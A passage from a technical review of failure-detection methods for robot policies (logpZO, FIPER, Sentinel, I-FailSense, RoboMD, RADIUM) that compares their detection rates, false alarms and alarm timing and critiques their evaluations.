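logpZO would have been a reasonable choice. It came first in at least nine of 16 simulated comparisons and seven of 12 on hardware, while RND came first in two and none. However, each setting counted twice, once for balanced accuracy and once for a weighted accuracy that multiplies the detection rate by the share of successful rollouts. In the can task, where 98% of the ordinary rollouts succeeded, a detector that flagged everything would score 98% on the weighted measure.

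Picking the best of several scores also favors lucky ones, especially in small tests. Some hardware test sets had 20 rollouts with only two failures. If each of seven scores had an independent 50% chance of catching each failure, any given score would catch both 25% of the time, but the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.75⁷, or 87%. Real scores tested on the same rollouts are not independent, so the effect is usually smaller, but the winning score's measured performance still tends to be too high.

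### The cost of treating novelty as failure

Xu and colleagues partly defend the detectors that, with thresholds set from familiar conditions, flagged nearly every successful run with a changed towel. They suggest that many of these runs were slow or jerky and perhaps ought to count as failures. That may be true of some, but a person who wanted a spill wiped up would probably still count them as successes. Thresholds from familiar conditions did work well for the simulated camera bump.

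To fix this, the team set a new threshold from successful rollouts in the new setting. It used 17 successes for the crumpled towel, a task the policy completed in 58% of its attempts, so collecting them would take about 29 attempts. The detector still needs no list of failures, but someone has to know in advance which new conditions the robot will meet, such as a crumpled towel.

Harmless novelty can cause most of the false alarms even when it is rare. Suppose a robot completes 1,000 successful runs, 100 of which include something new but harmless, such as a different tablecloth. If the detector flags 5% of the ordinary successes and 90% of the unfamiliar ones, it raises 45 + 90 = 135 false alarms. Two-thirds of them come from a tenth of the runs, although the detector still meets a 5% limit in ordinary conditions. SAFE trains on failures as well as successes because of this problem.

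Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Such a detector could fail to flag an object that the robot had released in the wrong place.

### FIPER: unfamiliar observations and scattered plans

Römer and colleagues designed FIPER to avoid raising alarms when a policy can handle an unfamiliar situation. It raises an alarm only if both recent observations have been unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions have been uncertain.

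For the observations, FIPER uses a version of RND called RND-OE. Its input is the policy's own numerical summary of the images and the robot's state:

s_O(t) = |copy(O_t) − fixed(O_t)|

The policy learned this summary while learning to act, so it should leave out visual details that don't affect the actions. RND worked significantly worse on raw images.

For the actions, FIPER takes advantage of the randomness in many modern policies, which can produce different plans from the same observation. It samples a batch of 30 to 256 plans, each covering the next H steps. For each future step i, it divides the space of possible gripper positions into cells and computes the *entropy*, a measure of how widely the plans are spread among the cells:

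E_i = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of plans that put the gripper in cell c. The action-chunk entropy, or ACE, is the total over the planned steps:

s_A(t) = E_0 + E_1 + … + E_(H−1)

Suppose the robot has to get around an obstacle and the policy samples 32 plans. If 16 go left into one cell and 16 go right into another, the entropy is 1 bit. If the plans spread evenly over eight cells, it is 3 bits. Variance would be a poor substitute because it would be high when plans split left and right, even though both routes would work.

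FIPER then adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so that one odd image is less likely to cause an alarm:

η_O(t) = s_O(t) + s_O(t−1) + …, over the last w_O steps

η_A(t) = s_A(t) + s_A(t−1) + …, over the last w_A steps

alarm at t if η_O(t) > γ_O(t) and η_A(t) > γ_A(t)

The thresholds γ_O and γ_A come from successful rollouts. Requiring both conditions can't produce more false alarms than requiring either one alone, so any conformal limit on the individual false-alarm rates also applies to the combination.

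### A new tablecloth and a slipping mug

In this invented example, a robot puts mugs on a shelf. Each total is divided by its threshold, so a value above 1 means the total exceeded the threshold.

| Run | Outcome | Observations | Actions | Novelty alone | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The table has a new blue cloth | Success | 1.8 | 0.6 | False alarm | Silent |
| The mug slips a little in the gripper and later falls off the shelf | Failure | 0.7 | 0.5 | Missed | Missed |
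| A vase stands in the way and the robot knocks it over | Failure | 1.6 | 0.7 | Caught | Missed |

The cloth makes every image unfamiliar, but the policy's plans still agree, so FIPER avoids the false alarm. When the mug slips, each image resembles one from a successful run and the policy plans its usual movement, so neither detector responds. In the vase example, the scene is unfamiliar, but the sampled plans all follow the same path into the vase, so FIPER's second condition is not met and it misses the failure.

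### What the second signal added

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. In simulation, robots pushed blocks into boxes of the same colour, placed a block in a target area and moved a T-shaped object into position. On hardware, one robot folded a rope into a pretzel shape and another pushed a chair under a table. To cause failures, the team varied the blocks, the targets, the rope and the chair's starting position. They trained and calibrated the detector on 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and ten for each physical one.

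The table gives detection and false-alarm rates in percent.

| Task | FIPER, detected | FIPER, false alarms | logpZO, detected | logpZO, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 75 | 43 | 57 | 23 |
| Placing a block | 84 | 38 | 48 | 10 |
| Pushing a T-shape | 98 | 56 | 17 | 7 |
| Rope pretzel | 100 | 30 | 54 | 24 |
| Pushing a chair | 100 | 7 | 100 | 17 |
| Average | 92 | 35 | 55 | 16 |

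FIPER caught many more failures than logpZO, but it also flagged about twice as many successful runs. Its average balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO. On average, FIPER's alarms came after 30% of the maximum rollout length, compared with 35% for logpZO.

The next table shows how much each of FIPER's signals contributed, again in percent.

| Alarm rule | Detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
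|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar observations only | 89 | 55 | 67 |
| Uncertain actions only | 92 | 44 | 74 |
| Either signal | 93 | 57 | 68 |
| Both signals, main version | 92 | 35 | 78 |
| Both signals, conformal band | 72 | 16 | 78 |

Adding the observation signal to the action signal cut false alarms from 44% to 35% without reducing detection. Nearly all the gain in balanced accuracy came from the physical tasks, which had only 20 test rollouts each. In the simulated tasks, FIPER was within one point of the action signal alone. In the chair task, FIPER scored 96% and the action signal alone scored 80%, but that difference comes from about four successful rollouts that FIPER correctly did not flag.

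The main version's 35% false-alarm rate is far above the 1–10% limits the team set. Its threshold treats each time step separately, so the conformal guarantee doesn't apply. The conformal band reduced false alarms to 16% but delayed alarms from 30% to 47% of the maximum rollout length. Even 16% exceeds the limits, partly because many test runs were in changed conditions. The team also trained RND-OE and set its threshold on the same rollouts, which can make the normal scores, and therefore the threshold, too low.

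FIPER doesn't train on failures, but Römer and colleagues used them to choose its settings. For every method, they tried windows of up to 50 steps and three types of threshold, then reported the combination with the best balance of accuracy and speed on the test tasks. FIPER had two windows to adjust, one more than each of the other methods. The chosen windows were 25 and 50 steps, but no chair rollout lasted more than 22, so in that task FIPER added up the scores for the entire rollout.

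The best rule depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Römer and colleagues suggest that raising an alarm on either signal may be best where a failure could hurt someone or damage expensive equipment. In a warehouse, a misplaced box may do little harm, but a person has to check every false alarm. They acknowledge that 78% may be too low for an assembly line, which needs both reliable detection and few interruptions.

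### Retests on larger policies

In 2026, some of FIPER's developers tested its signals on larger policies trained for many tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* concludes that unfamiliar observations alone are not a reliable sign of failure for such policies. The tests included altered simulations and real scenes with extra objects in the background, such as fruit or a pan. logpZO flagged 42% of successful runs and RND-OE flagged 46%.

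The team's new score flagged 19%. It measures how much predictions disagree between two copies of the policy fine-tuned on the same data in different orders. Its balanced accuracy averaged 72%, compared with 64% for logpZO and 61% for ACE. The team tested RND-OE and ACE separately and didn't report FIPER's combination of the two, so these results don't show whether the combination would also have done worse than the new score.

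Other retests of logpZO gave mixed results. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that, with the policy π0.5, logpZO's balanced accuracy was 62% on familiar tasks and 67% on unseen ones, while RND's fell from 63% to 55%. On a physical robot, logpZO scored from 66% on unseen tasks with cubes to 90% on familiar kitchen tasks. *ActProbe* (2026) tested a version of logpZO that learns from action sequences instead of observations. Over the first quarter of each rollout, this version's AUROC ranged from 53% to 74% across tests.

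### Failures that look familiar

*RAFAIL* (2026) argues that detectors of this kind usually can't tell failures from harmless deviations and may also miss subtle failures. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed evidence of the missed failures. The team recorded 320 failed and 80 successful rollouts of four surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back tissue, and sorted the failures into 20 task-specific kinds. The detectors learned only from successes, so none of these kinds were in their training data.

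The table shows how many failures logpZO, RND and action entropy caught. The first two used the camera on the robot's wrist.

| Failure | logpZO | RND | Action entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blood obscures the view | 40 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| An extra needle appears | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The needle starts in an unfamiliar place | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| The robot holds the needle insecurely | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
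| The needle slips | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A ring slips | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The camera image freezes | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All 320 failures | 61.9% | 42.2% | 29.4% |

logpZO and RND did well when something visibly new appeared and poorly when an object slipped or the image froze. A frozen image can look exactly like one from a successful run. False-alarm rates were only 2.5% for logpZO and RND and zero for action entropy, but the team had not deliberately changed anything in the 80 successful rollouts. The low rates therefore don't show how the detectors would respond to harmless novelty.

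RND and action entropy mostly caught different failures, so a rule that requires both signals would miss most of them. For each kind of failure, such a rule can catch no more than the weaker signal did, which adds up to at most 50 of the 320 failures (16%) across all 20 kinds. An alarm on either signal would have caught at least 179 (56%), with no more than 2.5% false alarms. These figures apply to Huang and colleagues' versions of the two signals and their thresholds. FIPER's longer windows and more sensitive thresholds might catch more.

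Huang and colleagues' own detector, FoMo-FD, also learns only from successes, but it scores changes over time. A flow model learns how the view normally changes over four steps, given the preceding images and the commanded actions. The detector then measures how unusual the actual change is. A slipping needle may look normal in any single image, but its movement doesn't match the commands.

With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD caught 95.6% of the failures, including all 40 in which a needle or ring slipped, with 2.5% false alarms. With a fixed camera further away, it caught only 46.2%, slightly fewer than logpZO. The team caused most of the test failures deliberately by moving objects, altering commands or freezing images. The wrist-camera version caught 98.7% of those, compared with 87.8% of the 90 failures the policy produced on its own.

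## Sentinel: failures that look like normal behaviour

In one simulated task, two robot arms have to cover a white box with a black blanket. When the box is in an unfamiliar place, they tend to let go of the blanket before reaching it. Their plans usually stay consistent, so a detector that looks for uncertain or unsteady plans finds few signs of the failure. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor designed to catch both these failures and more obvious ones. Agia's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), presents the same system and results.

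Sentinel divides failures into two types. In an *erratic failure*, the policy keeps changing its plans, and the robot may jitter or bump into things. In a *task-progression failure*, the plans stay consistent, but the robot stalls, drifts away or puts an object in the wrong place. A separate detector covers each type, and either can raise the alarm. Sentinel needs successful rollouts, a written description of the task and a time limit, but like FAIL-Detect and FIPER, it uses no recorded failures.

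### How STAC compares successive plans

The detector for erratic failures is STAC, short for "statistical measures of temporal action consistency". Like FIPER's entropy score, it requires a policy whose plans are partly random. In the tests, each plan covered 16 actions. The robot carried out the first four or eight, depending on the task, before planning again, so the old and new plans overlapped by 12 or eight actions. If the scene develops as expected, the new plans should resemble the old ones where they overlap.

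Two single plans can differ by chance, so STAC samples a batch of 32 or 256 plans each time and compares whole batches. One way to do this, called maximum mean discrepancy, starts with the similarity of two plans, a and b, over the actions they share:

similarity(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|² / β)

Identical plans have a similarity of 1 and very different ones a similarity near 0. The constant β controls how quickly similarity falls as plans move apart. The difference between two batches is then:

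D = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

STAC adds up D over the rollout and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. In the tests, the threshold was the 95% quantile of the final sums from successful rollouts. Adding up the differences lets STAC detect persistent jitter even when no single change of plan is large.

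Suppose a plan that passes an obstacle on the left has the value −1, one that passes it on the right has the value +1, and β is 1. The similarity of a left plan and a right plan is exp(−4), or 0.018. If every old plan goes left and every new plan goes right, D is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.018 = 1.96. If both batches split evenly between left and right, the average similarity is 0.509 within each batch and between them, so D is 0. FIPER's entropy would be 1 bit for each of these split batches, even though the plans have not changed.

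### A low score for a confident mistake

In this invented example, a robot has to put a used battery in a recycling box, and the threshold is 0.50.

| Run | D each time the robot plans again | Sum | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery goes in the recycling box | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.32 | Silent |
| The robot wavers between two ways around a lamp and knocks it over | 0.06, 0.41, 0.72, 0.65, 0.30 | 2.14 | Alarm at the third comparison |
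| The battery goes in the waste bin | 0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.23 | Silent |

The run that ends at the waste bin has the lowest sum of the three runs because the robot never changes its plan. STAC has no information about where the battery should go, so a lower threshold would flag the successful run before this one.

STAC is also sensitive to how often the robot plans. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, STAC caught 95% of failures when the robot carried out eight actions between plans, but only 61% when it carried out two. Agia and colleagues suggest that two actions change too little for the plans to diverge.

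### Asking a model about progress

The other half of Sentinel uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress. Sentinel sends the model images from the attempt so far, about one per second, with a detailed description of the task. It also sends the elapsed time and the time limit, because a slow robot halfway through a task can look much like one that is stuck.

The prompt tells the model to write its own questions about how the robot and the objects moved, answer them, judge whether the robot can still finish in time, and end with "ok" or "failure". Agia and colleagues found that the model described the video more accurately when it wrote the questions than when they supplied them. In the tests, they queried the model twice per attempt.

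The model needs the earlier images as well as the latest one. In a task where two robots close a box with three lids, GPT-4o flagged every successful attempt as a failure when given only one image. That image did not make clear whether the lids were closed, so the model answered "failure" once the time had run out. With the full series of images, its false-alarm rate was 9%.

The three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are no longer current, and their results varied widely between tasks. With the basic video prompt, GPT-4o flagged 95% of successful attempts at the blanket task, while Claude flagged 16%. For closing the box, Claude flagged 65% and GPT-4o 9%. The team used GPT-4o for the box and Claude for the blanket, where it also took a majority vote over three prompts, one with a video of a successful attempt and another with images of the finished task. Anyone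 choosing a model for a new task would need recorded attempts with known outcomes, though successful attempts alone would have been enough to rule out GPT-4o for the blanket.

### What each half caught

To cause failures, the team changed the size of the box with lids, the starting position of the box under the blanket, and the starting position of a chair that a physical robot had to push under a table. The results table gives detection and false-alarm rates in percent. Box closing appears twice because one set of changes mostly caused erratic failures and another mostly caused a lack of progress.

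| Test | STAC, detected | STAC, false alarms | Model, detected | Model, false alarms | Both, detected | Both, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mostly erratic failures | 99 | 6 | 77 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Closing a box, mostly lack of progress | 65 | 3 | 88 | 11 | 96 | 14 |
| Covering a box with a blanket | 12 | 7 | 85 | 7 | 88 | 11 |
| Pushing a chair, physical robot | 80 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

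The blanket task shows most clearly why Sentinel needs both halves. STAC flagged 12% of the failures and 7% of the successes, so it barely separated the two, while the model caught most of the failures. If Sentinel had required both signals to agree, as FIPER does, it could have caught no more than 12% of the failures here. But raising the alarm on either signal can also produce more false alarms. For the mostly erratic failures, adding the model raised detection by one point and roughly doubled the false alarms.

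The chair results come from ten failures and ten successes, so a single attempt changes the detection rate or the false alarm rate by ten percentage points. The team also set STAC's threshold for that task from ten successful rollouts, too few for conformal prediction to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

STAC raised far fewer false alarms over harmless changes than detectors that respond to unfamiliar scenes. When the box was a different size but the robots still closed it, three such detectors flagged every successful attempt, while STAC flagged 7%. The second and third rows of the table provide little evidence about these false alarms, because the robots in those tests almost never succeeded under changed conditions and nearly all their successes came under familiar ones.

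### Slow checks and late alarms

The next table gives the average alarm time, in seconds from the start of a failed attempt. The simulated results are for changed conditions. Each average covers only the failures that the detector caught.

| Test | Time limit | STAC | Model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, mostly erratic failures | 24 | 14.7 | 21.0 | 14.3 |
| Closing a box, mostly lack of progress | 24 | 9.1 | 22.0 | 12.2 |
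| Covering a box with a blanket | 13 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 8.7 |
| Pushing a chair, physical robot | – | 9.8 | 12.9 | 9.6 |

The combined figure of 8.7 seconds for the blanket looks too low, because STAC caught few of those failures and the model's alarms came at 12.0 seconds on average.

In the simulated tasks, the model usually raised its alarm when the time had almost run out. GPT-4o also took 14 seconds on average to answer. The table's times probably leave this out, because the team ran the detectors on recorded attempts and noted the step at which each one gave a warning. If so, an alarm based on the first 21 seconds of a box-closing attempt would arrive after about 35 seconds, past the limit of 24. Agia and colleagues accept the delay because they expect these failures to develop slowly and not to need urgent intervention. A simple timer could also stop a robot at the limit, but unlike the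 model, it could not estimate whether the task was finished.

Xu and colleagues criticise STAC as too slow. In their tests it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.033 to 0.04 seconds for logpZO, the best of their own scores. It usually raised its alarm after an average successful run would have ended, which they consider too late to be practical. Its accuracy was more competitive, with the best result in four of 16 simulated comparisons. They left it out of their tests on physical robots because of the delay.

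They also left out the vision-language model to keep the system as close to real time as possible, so they tested only half of Sentinel. The model might have caught more failures, but it was slower than STAC in Agia and colleagues' tests, so it probably wouldn't have made the alarms much earlier.

The batch size explains part of the disagreement over speed. Agia and colleagues describe the computation STAC needs as negligible, and they used 32 plans per batch for the box and blanket tasks. Xu and colleagues used 256, following the settings for the T-shaped block. The robots closing the box replanned every 0.8 seconds, so a 1.45-second check would fall behind. A smaller batch would be faster, but Xu and colleagues warn that it would make the comparison less reliable.

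The threshold also causes late alarms, and faster hardware would not change that. STAC's running sum must exceed the final totals of almost all successful runs, so only large changes of plan can trigger an alarm early on. Where failed runs last longer than successful ones, as in LIBERO, even a robot with steady plans may eventually cross the threshold. In the battery example, the sum for the waste-bin run grows by about 0.05 at each comparison. If the robot then hovered over the bin, the sum would pass 0.50 at about the eleventh comparison. The alarm would be correct, but it would mainly reflect how long the run had lasted.

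### The wrong task, done well

Sentinel's tests used a separate policy for each task. A robot that takes instructions can also fail by competently doing something it was not told to do. Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, call this *semantic misalignment*. In one of their examples, the robot is told to turn a pink block to the left but turns it to the right.

The team needed no failed attempts to label its training data. It took recordings of people operating a simulated robot in CALVIN, a benchmark with 34 tasks. A recording counted as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with a different one from the same category, such as lifting the blue block instead of the red one. Half the examples were successes and half were failures. The robot moves competently in all of them, so the detector cannot rely on clumsy movements to identify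 failures and has to compare the recording with the instruction.

I-FailSense is based on PaliGemma 2, a fairly small vision-language model, which receives several moments of a recording side by side in one image. The team fine-tuned the model on these labels and then trained three small classifiers on features from different layers. The model has two votes and each classifier has one, and an attempt counts as a success if it gets at least three of the five votes. The experiments used recorded attempts, so they do not show how early I-FailSense could warn of a failure in progress.

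The paper reports accuracy, precision and recall, with successes as the positive class. The table converts these into detection and false-alarm rates, in percent. The unfamiliar data are AHA, which contains failures from another simulator, and DROID, which contains recordings from physical robots, half of them paired with the wrong instruction.

| Test data | Detector | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
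| CALVIN, one camera | I-FailSense | 87 | 6 |
| CALVIN, one camera | Qwen2.5-VL, not fine-tuned | 41 | 8 |
| CALVIN, one camera | GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 94 | 75 |
| AHA, two cameras | I-FailSense | 89 | Not measured |
| DROID, two cameras | I-FailSense, trained only in simulation | 92 | 68 |
| DROID, two cameras | I-FailSense, classifiers trained on DROID | 79 | 30 |
| DROID, two cameras | Qwen2.5-VL, not fine-tuned | 91 | 40 |

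On familiar data, I-FailSense was clearly better than the general-purpose models. Its result on AHA looks even more impressive, because about 85% of the failures there were control errors, such as a knife slipping out of the gripper, and I-FailSense's training labels included none. A detector trained specifically on AHA's failures caught only 70%. Grislain and colleagues argue that the skill carries over because detecting both kinds of failure requires checking whether the robot's movement matches the instruction.

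But the AHA test used 400 failures and no successes, so it could not reveal false alarms. These are a serious concern because on DROID, after training only in simulation, I-FailSense flagged 92% of the mismatched recordings but also 68% of the correct ones. Unfamiliar images may make it more likely to output "failure". The paper instead interprets the DROID result as difficulty in recognising real failures, but that contradicts its own definition of recall. On either interpretation, training in simulation did not prepare the detector well for physical robots.

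Training the classifiers on DROID reduced the false alarms and raised accuracy from 62% to 74%. Qwen2.5-VL, a larger model, reached 75% without training on the task.

### Are two types still a list?

Unlike VLA-TuG's ten names, Sentinel's two types cover every failure to finish a task, because Agia and colleagues define one type as everything the other leaves out. The robot's behaviour is either erratic or not, so a failure such as a dropped blanket or a stalled arm fits one of the types even if nobody foresaw it.

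Sentinel's definition of failure covers only tasks that the robot does not complete in time. If the robots close the box but damage its lids, the attempt counts as a success. Agia and colleagues recommend excluding such attempts when setting STAC's threshold, because otherwise the damaging behaviour would count as normal. For the simulated tasks, they reviewed the successful rollouts by hand and removed those with unacceptable behaviour, such as jitter, so someone still had to notice the behaviour and judge it unacceptable. The prompt for the vision-language model mentions unsafe actions, but the tests measured only whether the detectors could predict task completion.

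Both detectors can also miss a failure that belongs to one of the two types. If a lid looked closed but had not latched, the plans would be steady and the video would be convincing. Agia acknowledges that Sentinel is not guaranteed to detect failures. He also says that the two types may not cover every failure, and suggests adding others or dividing them further.

The more doubtful assumption is that a robot with steady plans can wait for a slow check. A robot could pour coffee over a laptop in one smooth movement, and a warning 14 seconds later would come too late. The Cruise car was also carrying out a planned manoeuvre when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. Both failures need a fast response, but Sentinel would assign them to its slower detector.

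## RoboMD and simulation: searching for failures before use

To test their detectors, FIPER and Sentinel had to make robots fail. They used disturbances chosen by hand, such as moving a box or a chair, so they tested only the ones people had thought of. A search program can try many more before anyone uses the robot. Foresight and ReAP also predict failures, but during a task, from the actions the robot is about to take.

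These searches find conditions under which a robot fails, such as a red table. The papers often call these conditions "failure modes", but they don't show how the robot fails. On a red table, the robot might miss its grasp or knock the object over, and someone has to watch the attempt to find out which.

### Learning which changes break a policy

Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, trained a network to find scene changes that make a robot's policy fail. The network learns by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Each action changes the scene. The robot then attempts its task, and the network earns a positive reward if the robot fails and a negative one if it succeeds. The changes add up until the robot fails, so the network might turn the table black, then dim the light to 50%, then resize the table. The network needs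 only the outcome of each attempt, so it can test any kind of policy.

For a simulated robot lifting a cube, the list had 21 changes: four cube colours, four table colours, three cube sizes, two table sizes, four robot colours and four kinds of lighting. After training, the search network uses softmax to give each change a probability, and Sagar and colleagues interpret these probabilities as showing where the policy is likely to fail. But as with failure labels, the probabilities always add up to 100%, so they can only rank the changes. One change would rank first even if none caused many failures.

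### From a list to a continuous space

People also have to write that list. To search beyond it, RoboMD uses an *embedding*, which represents each scene as 512 numbers so that related scenes lie close together. The team first recorded attempts under various changes and labelled each one a success or a failure. One network processes the image, CLIP processes a short description, and a further layer combines the results into the embedding.

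Training teaches the embedding to predict the outcome and to group attempts by outcome. For two attempts a distance d apart, the grouping part of the loss is:

Same outcome: d

Different outcomes: max(0, m − d)

The constant m is the minimum distance that should separate successes from failures. If m is 1, two failures 0.3 apart add 0.3 to the loss, while a failure and a success 0.3 apart add 0.7. Once the failure and the success are at least 1 apart, the pair adds nothing.

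The search network can then choose any point in this space. A program finds the nearest labelled attempt and assumes the chosen point would have the same outcome. The network receives more reward for failures close to labelled attempts and a penalty for choosing the same point repeatedly.

This search takes few resources because neither a robot nor a simulator has to run, but the failures it finds are guesses. Sagar and colleagues acknowledge that some points don't match any physically possible scene. An engineer would still have to set up the scene and run the robot to confirm a failure.

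The guesses are reasonable only if outcomes change gradually across the space. In one check, the team reduced the strength of a red light in five steps. The policy failed at the two strongest settings and succeeded at the three weakest. The embedding moved steadily away from its starting point, with the largest jump where the outcome changed. This supports the assumption for one policy and one kind of change.

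### What RoboMD found

The main test used 500 pairs of attempts, each with one success and one failure, and the detector had to rank the failure as riskier. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. RoboMD averaged 81% over three simulated tasks, compared with 54% for GPT-4o given five examples. But RoboMD had an advantage because it had learned from many attempts by the policy under test.

RoboMD did worse on changes missing from its training data. Across 21 such changes, its accuracy ranged from 61% for moving a can to 80% for stacking. On a physical arm, it correctly ranked four objects by how likely the robot was to fail with them, but only one, a piece of bread, was new. If the other three were already in the right order, placing the bread at random would give the correct ranking one time in four.

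Sagar and colleagues also retrained the cube-lifting policy on failures that RoboMD had ranked highly.

| Failures used for retraining | Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.9% |
| Chosen with RoboMD | 1.29 GB | 92.8% |
| Three failures | 1.29 GB | 75.4% |
| Five failures | 2.15 GB | 81.3% |
| Six failures | 2.58 GB | 64.8% |
| All known failures | 9.00 GB | 85.5% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same amount of data, and they suggest that the choice of failures matters a great deal. But the results come from one policy on one task, and they are erratic. Increasing the number of failures used in retraining from five to six left the policy less accurate than it was before any retraining.

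RoboMD depends on what people already suspect, because the team chose the changes for its labelled attempts from earlier observations, assumptions and knowledge of conditions that often cause trouble. The embedding can extend those changes to a new colour or object, but it represents only what appears in an image or a description. A worn gripper pad that looks new would therefore have the same position in the embedding as a new one.

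### Weighing probability against harm

RoboMD's reward doesn't depend on how common a condition is. Green lighting that will never occur in a warehouse counts as much as a shadow that falls there every afternoon. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) and *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) account for how likely each condition is. Both methods need a simulator, a *prior* that gives the probability of each disturbance before any tests, and a *cost*, a number that measures how badly a run went.

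RADIUM counts a run as a failure if its cost reaches a threshold. The basic form of its rule gives each disturbance a weight:

weight = prior probability × exp(−shortfall)

The shortfall is how far the cost lies below the failure threshold, and it is zero if the robot fails. Suppose one disturbance has a probability of 0.10 and a shortfall of 2. Its weight is 0.10 × 0.135, or about 0.014. Another has a probability of only 0.02 but causes a failure, so its weight is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. The program will draw the second about 1.5 times as often as the first, although it is only a fifth as likely to occur. The first keeps some weight because a slightly stronger version of it might cause a failure.

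The version of the rule used for sampling is smoother and gives some extra weight to failures well above the threshold. The second disturbance would have a weight of 0.02 if its cost were exactly at the threshold, and the weight would rise towards 0.054 at much higher costs.

Dawson and Fan's earlier rule has no threshold:

weight = prior probability × exp(cost)

The difference matters for rare disasters. Suppose the failure threshold is 4, so the two disturbances above have costs of 2 and 4, and a third has a probability of 0.0005 and a cost of 9. The earlier rule would draw the third disturbance 69% of the time. The basic form of RADIUM's rule would draw it about 1.5% of the time, because once a run has failed, only the prior probability affects its weight. The earlier rule is therefore better for finding the worst accidents, while RADIUM's better shows which failures a robot is likely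 to have.

### Drawing failures from a simulator

A program usually can't calculate the weight of every disturbance because there are too many. It can instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples by taking many small random steps. The program starts from one disturbance, changes it slightly and runs the simulator. If the new weight is higher, it keeps the change. If the weight is lower, it keeps the change with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old, so a step from 0.02 down to 0.014 has a 70% chance of being kept. Over many steps, the program visits disturbances in proportion to their weights. Because it sometimes accepts a lower weight, it can leave one group of failures and find another.

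Some simulators can also calculate how a small change in each input would affect the cost, which lets the program aim its steps towards higher weights. Dawson and Fan found that this more than halved the number of steps needed, although each step typically took two to three times as long.

Both methods alternate between searching for failures and adjusting the robot's policy or plan to make those failures less severe. They search again after each change because the robot may now fail under different conditions.

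### Drones in the wind and a small race car

Dawson and Fan tested their method on simulated swarms of five and ten drones, which had to reach a goal through uncertain wind without losing contact with one another. Describing the disturbances took 1,280 numbers. Each method they compared planned flight paths and predicted five difficult cases for those paths. The team then tested the paths in 100,000 random cases.

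One rival method planned its paths against random disturbances, and the other repeatedly adjusted the disturbances to make them worse. The results of both wrongly suggested that every predicted failure had been repaired, but many of the random cases still went badly. Only the sampling method accurately predicted the worst performance of its own paths. Five cases can give false reassurance if they all come from the same part of the search space.

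RADIUM's hardware test used a one-tenth-scale car that had to overtake two others using images from a depth camera. Dawson and colleagues searched for failures and repaired the policy entirely in simulation, then tried the original and repaired policies on the physical car.

| Policy | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Failures in 20 physical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

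A crash that the search predicted for the original policy also happened on the physical car. Dawson and colleagues describe the repaired policy as five times safer, but the physical runs produced only five failures before the repair and one after. If the repair had made no difference, a result at least this favourable would still occur by chance about 9% of the time.

The evidence is stronger that the simulator underestimated the original policy's failure rate. If the true rate had been 4.4%, the chance of five or more failures in 20 physical runs would have been less than 1%.

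### Failures the simulator cannot produce

Both papers state that the search finds only failures the simulator can represent. *RADIUM* lists loose cables and dropped data packets among the causes it would miss. The same limit would apply to the San Francisco crash, because a simulator that removed a pedestrian from the scene after a collision could not show a car dragging her.

Dawson and Fan also had a robot arm push a bottle out of the way without knocking it over. Their simulator treated the bottle as a cylinder on a flat surface. They point out that an uneven table could catch the bottle's edge and flip it, which this simulator would not predict. The simulator could also predict falls that wouldn't happen, because it ignored the drop in friction once an object starts to slide. The repaired policy still pushed a real bottle safely, so even a crude simulator can help with the failures it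 covers.

The prior also limits the method. For the bottle, it allowed any mass from 0.1 to 1 kilogram, so a 1.5-kilogram bottle had zero probability and zero weight, whatever would happen when the robot pushed it. Errors within the allowed range can also change the results. In the worked example, if an engineer had entered a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.02 for the disturbance that causes a failure, its weight would have fallen below that of the near miss. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that the true probabilities may be uncertain and suggest developing versions of the method that tolerate such errors.

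The cost function also has to include the harm in question. The cost rose if the bottle tipped or failed to move, so a push that moved the bottle and cracked it without tipping it would have counted as a success.

### Correcting the simulator with a few real trials

In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) add a small number of trials on the physical robot to address what the simulator leaves out. In their first experiment, an arm had to push a T-shaped block to a target. The simulator represented the block and the tip pushing it, but not the arm that held the tip.

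The team ran the simulator from 900 starting positions at several levels of random error and marked the positions from which the policy failed. It then used the first ten of its 20 physical trials to test positions that looked safe in simulation, where any failure would be one the simulator had not predicted. A program chose widely spaced positions from which the simulated block travelled a long way, because those runs covered more of the table.

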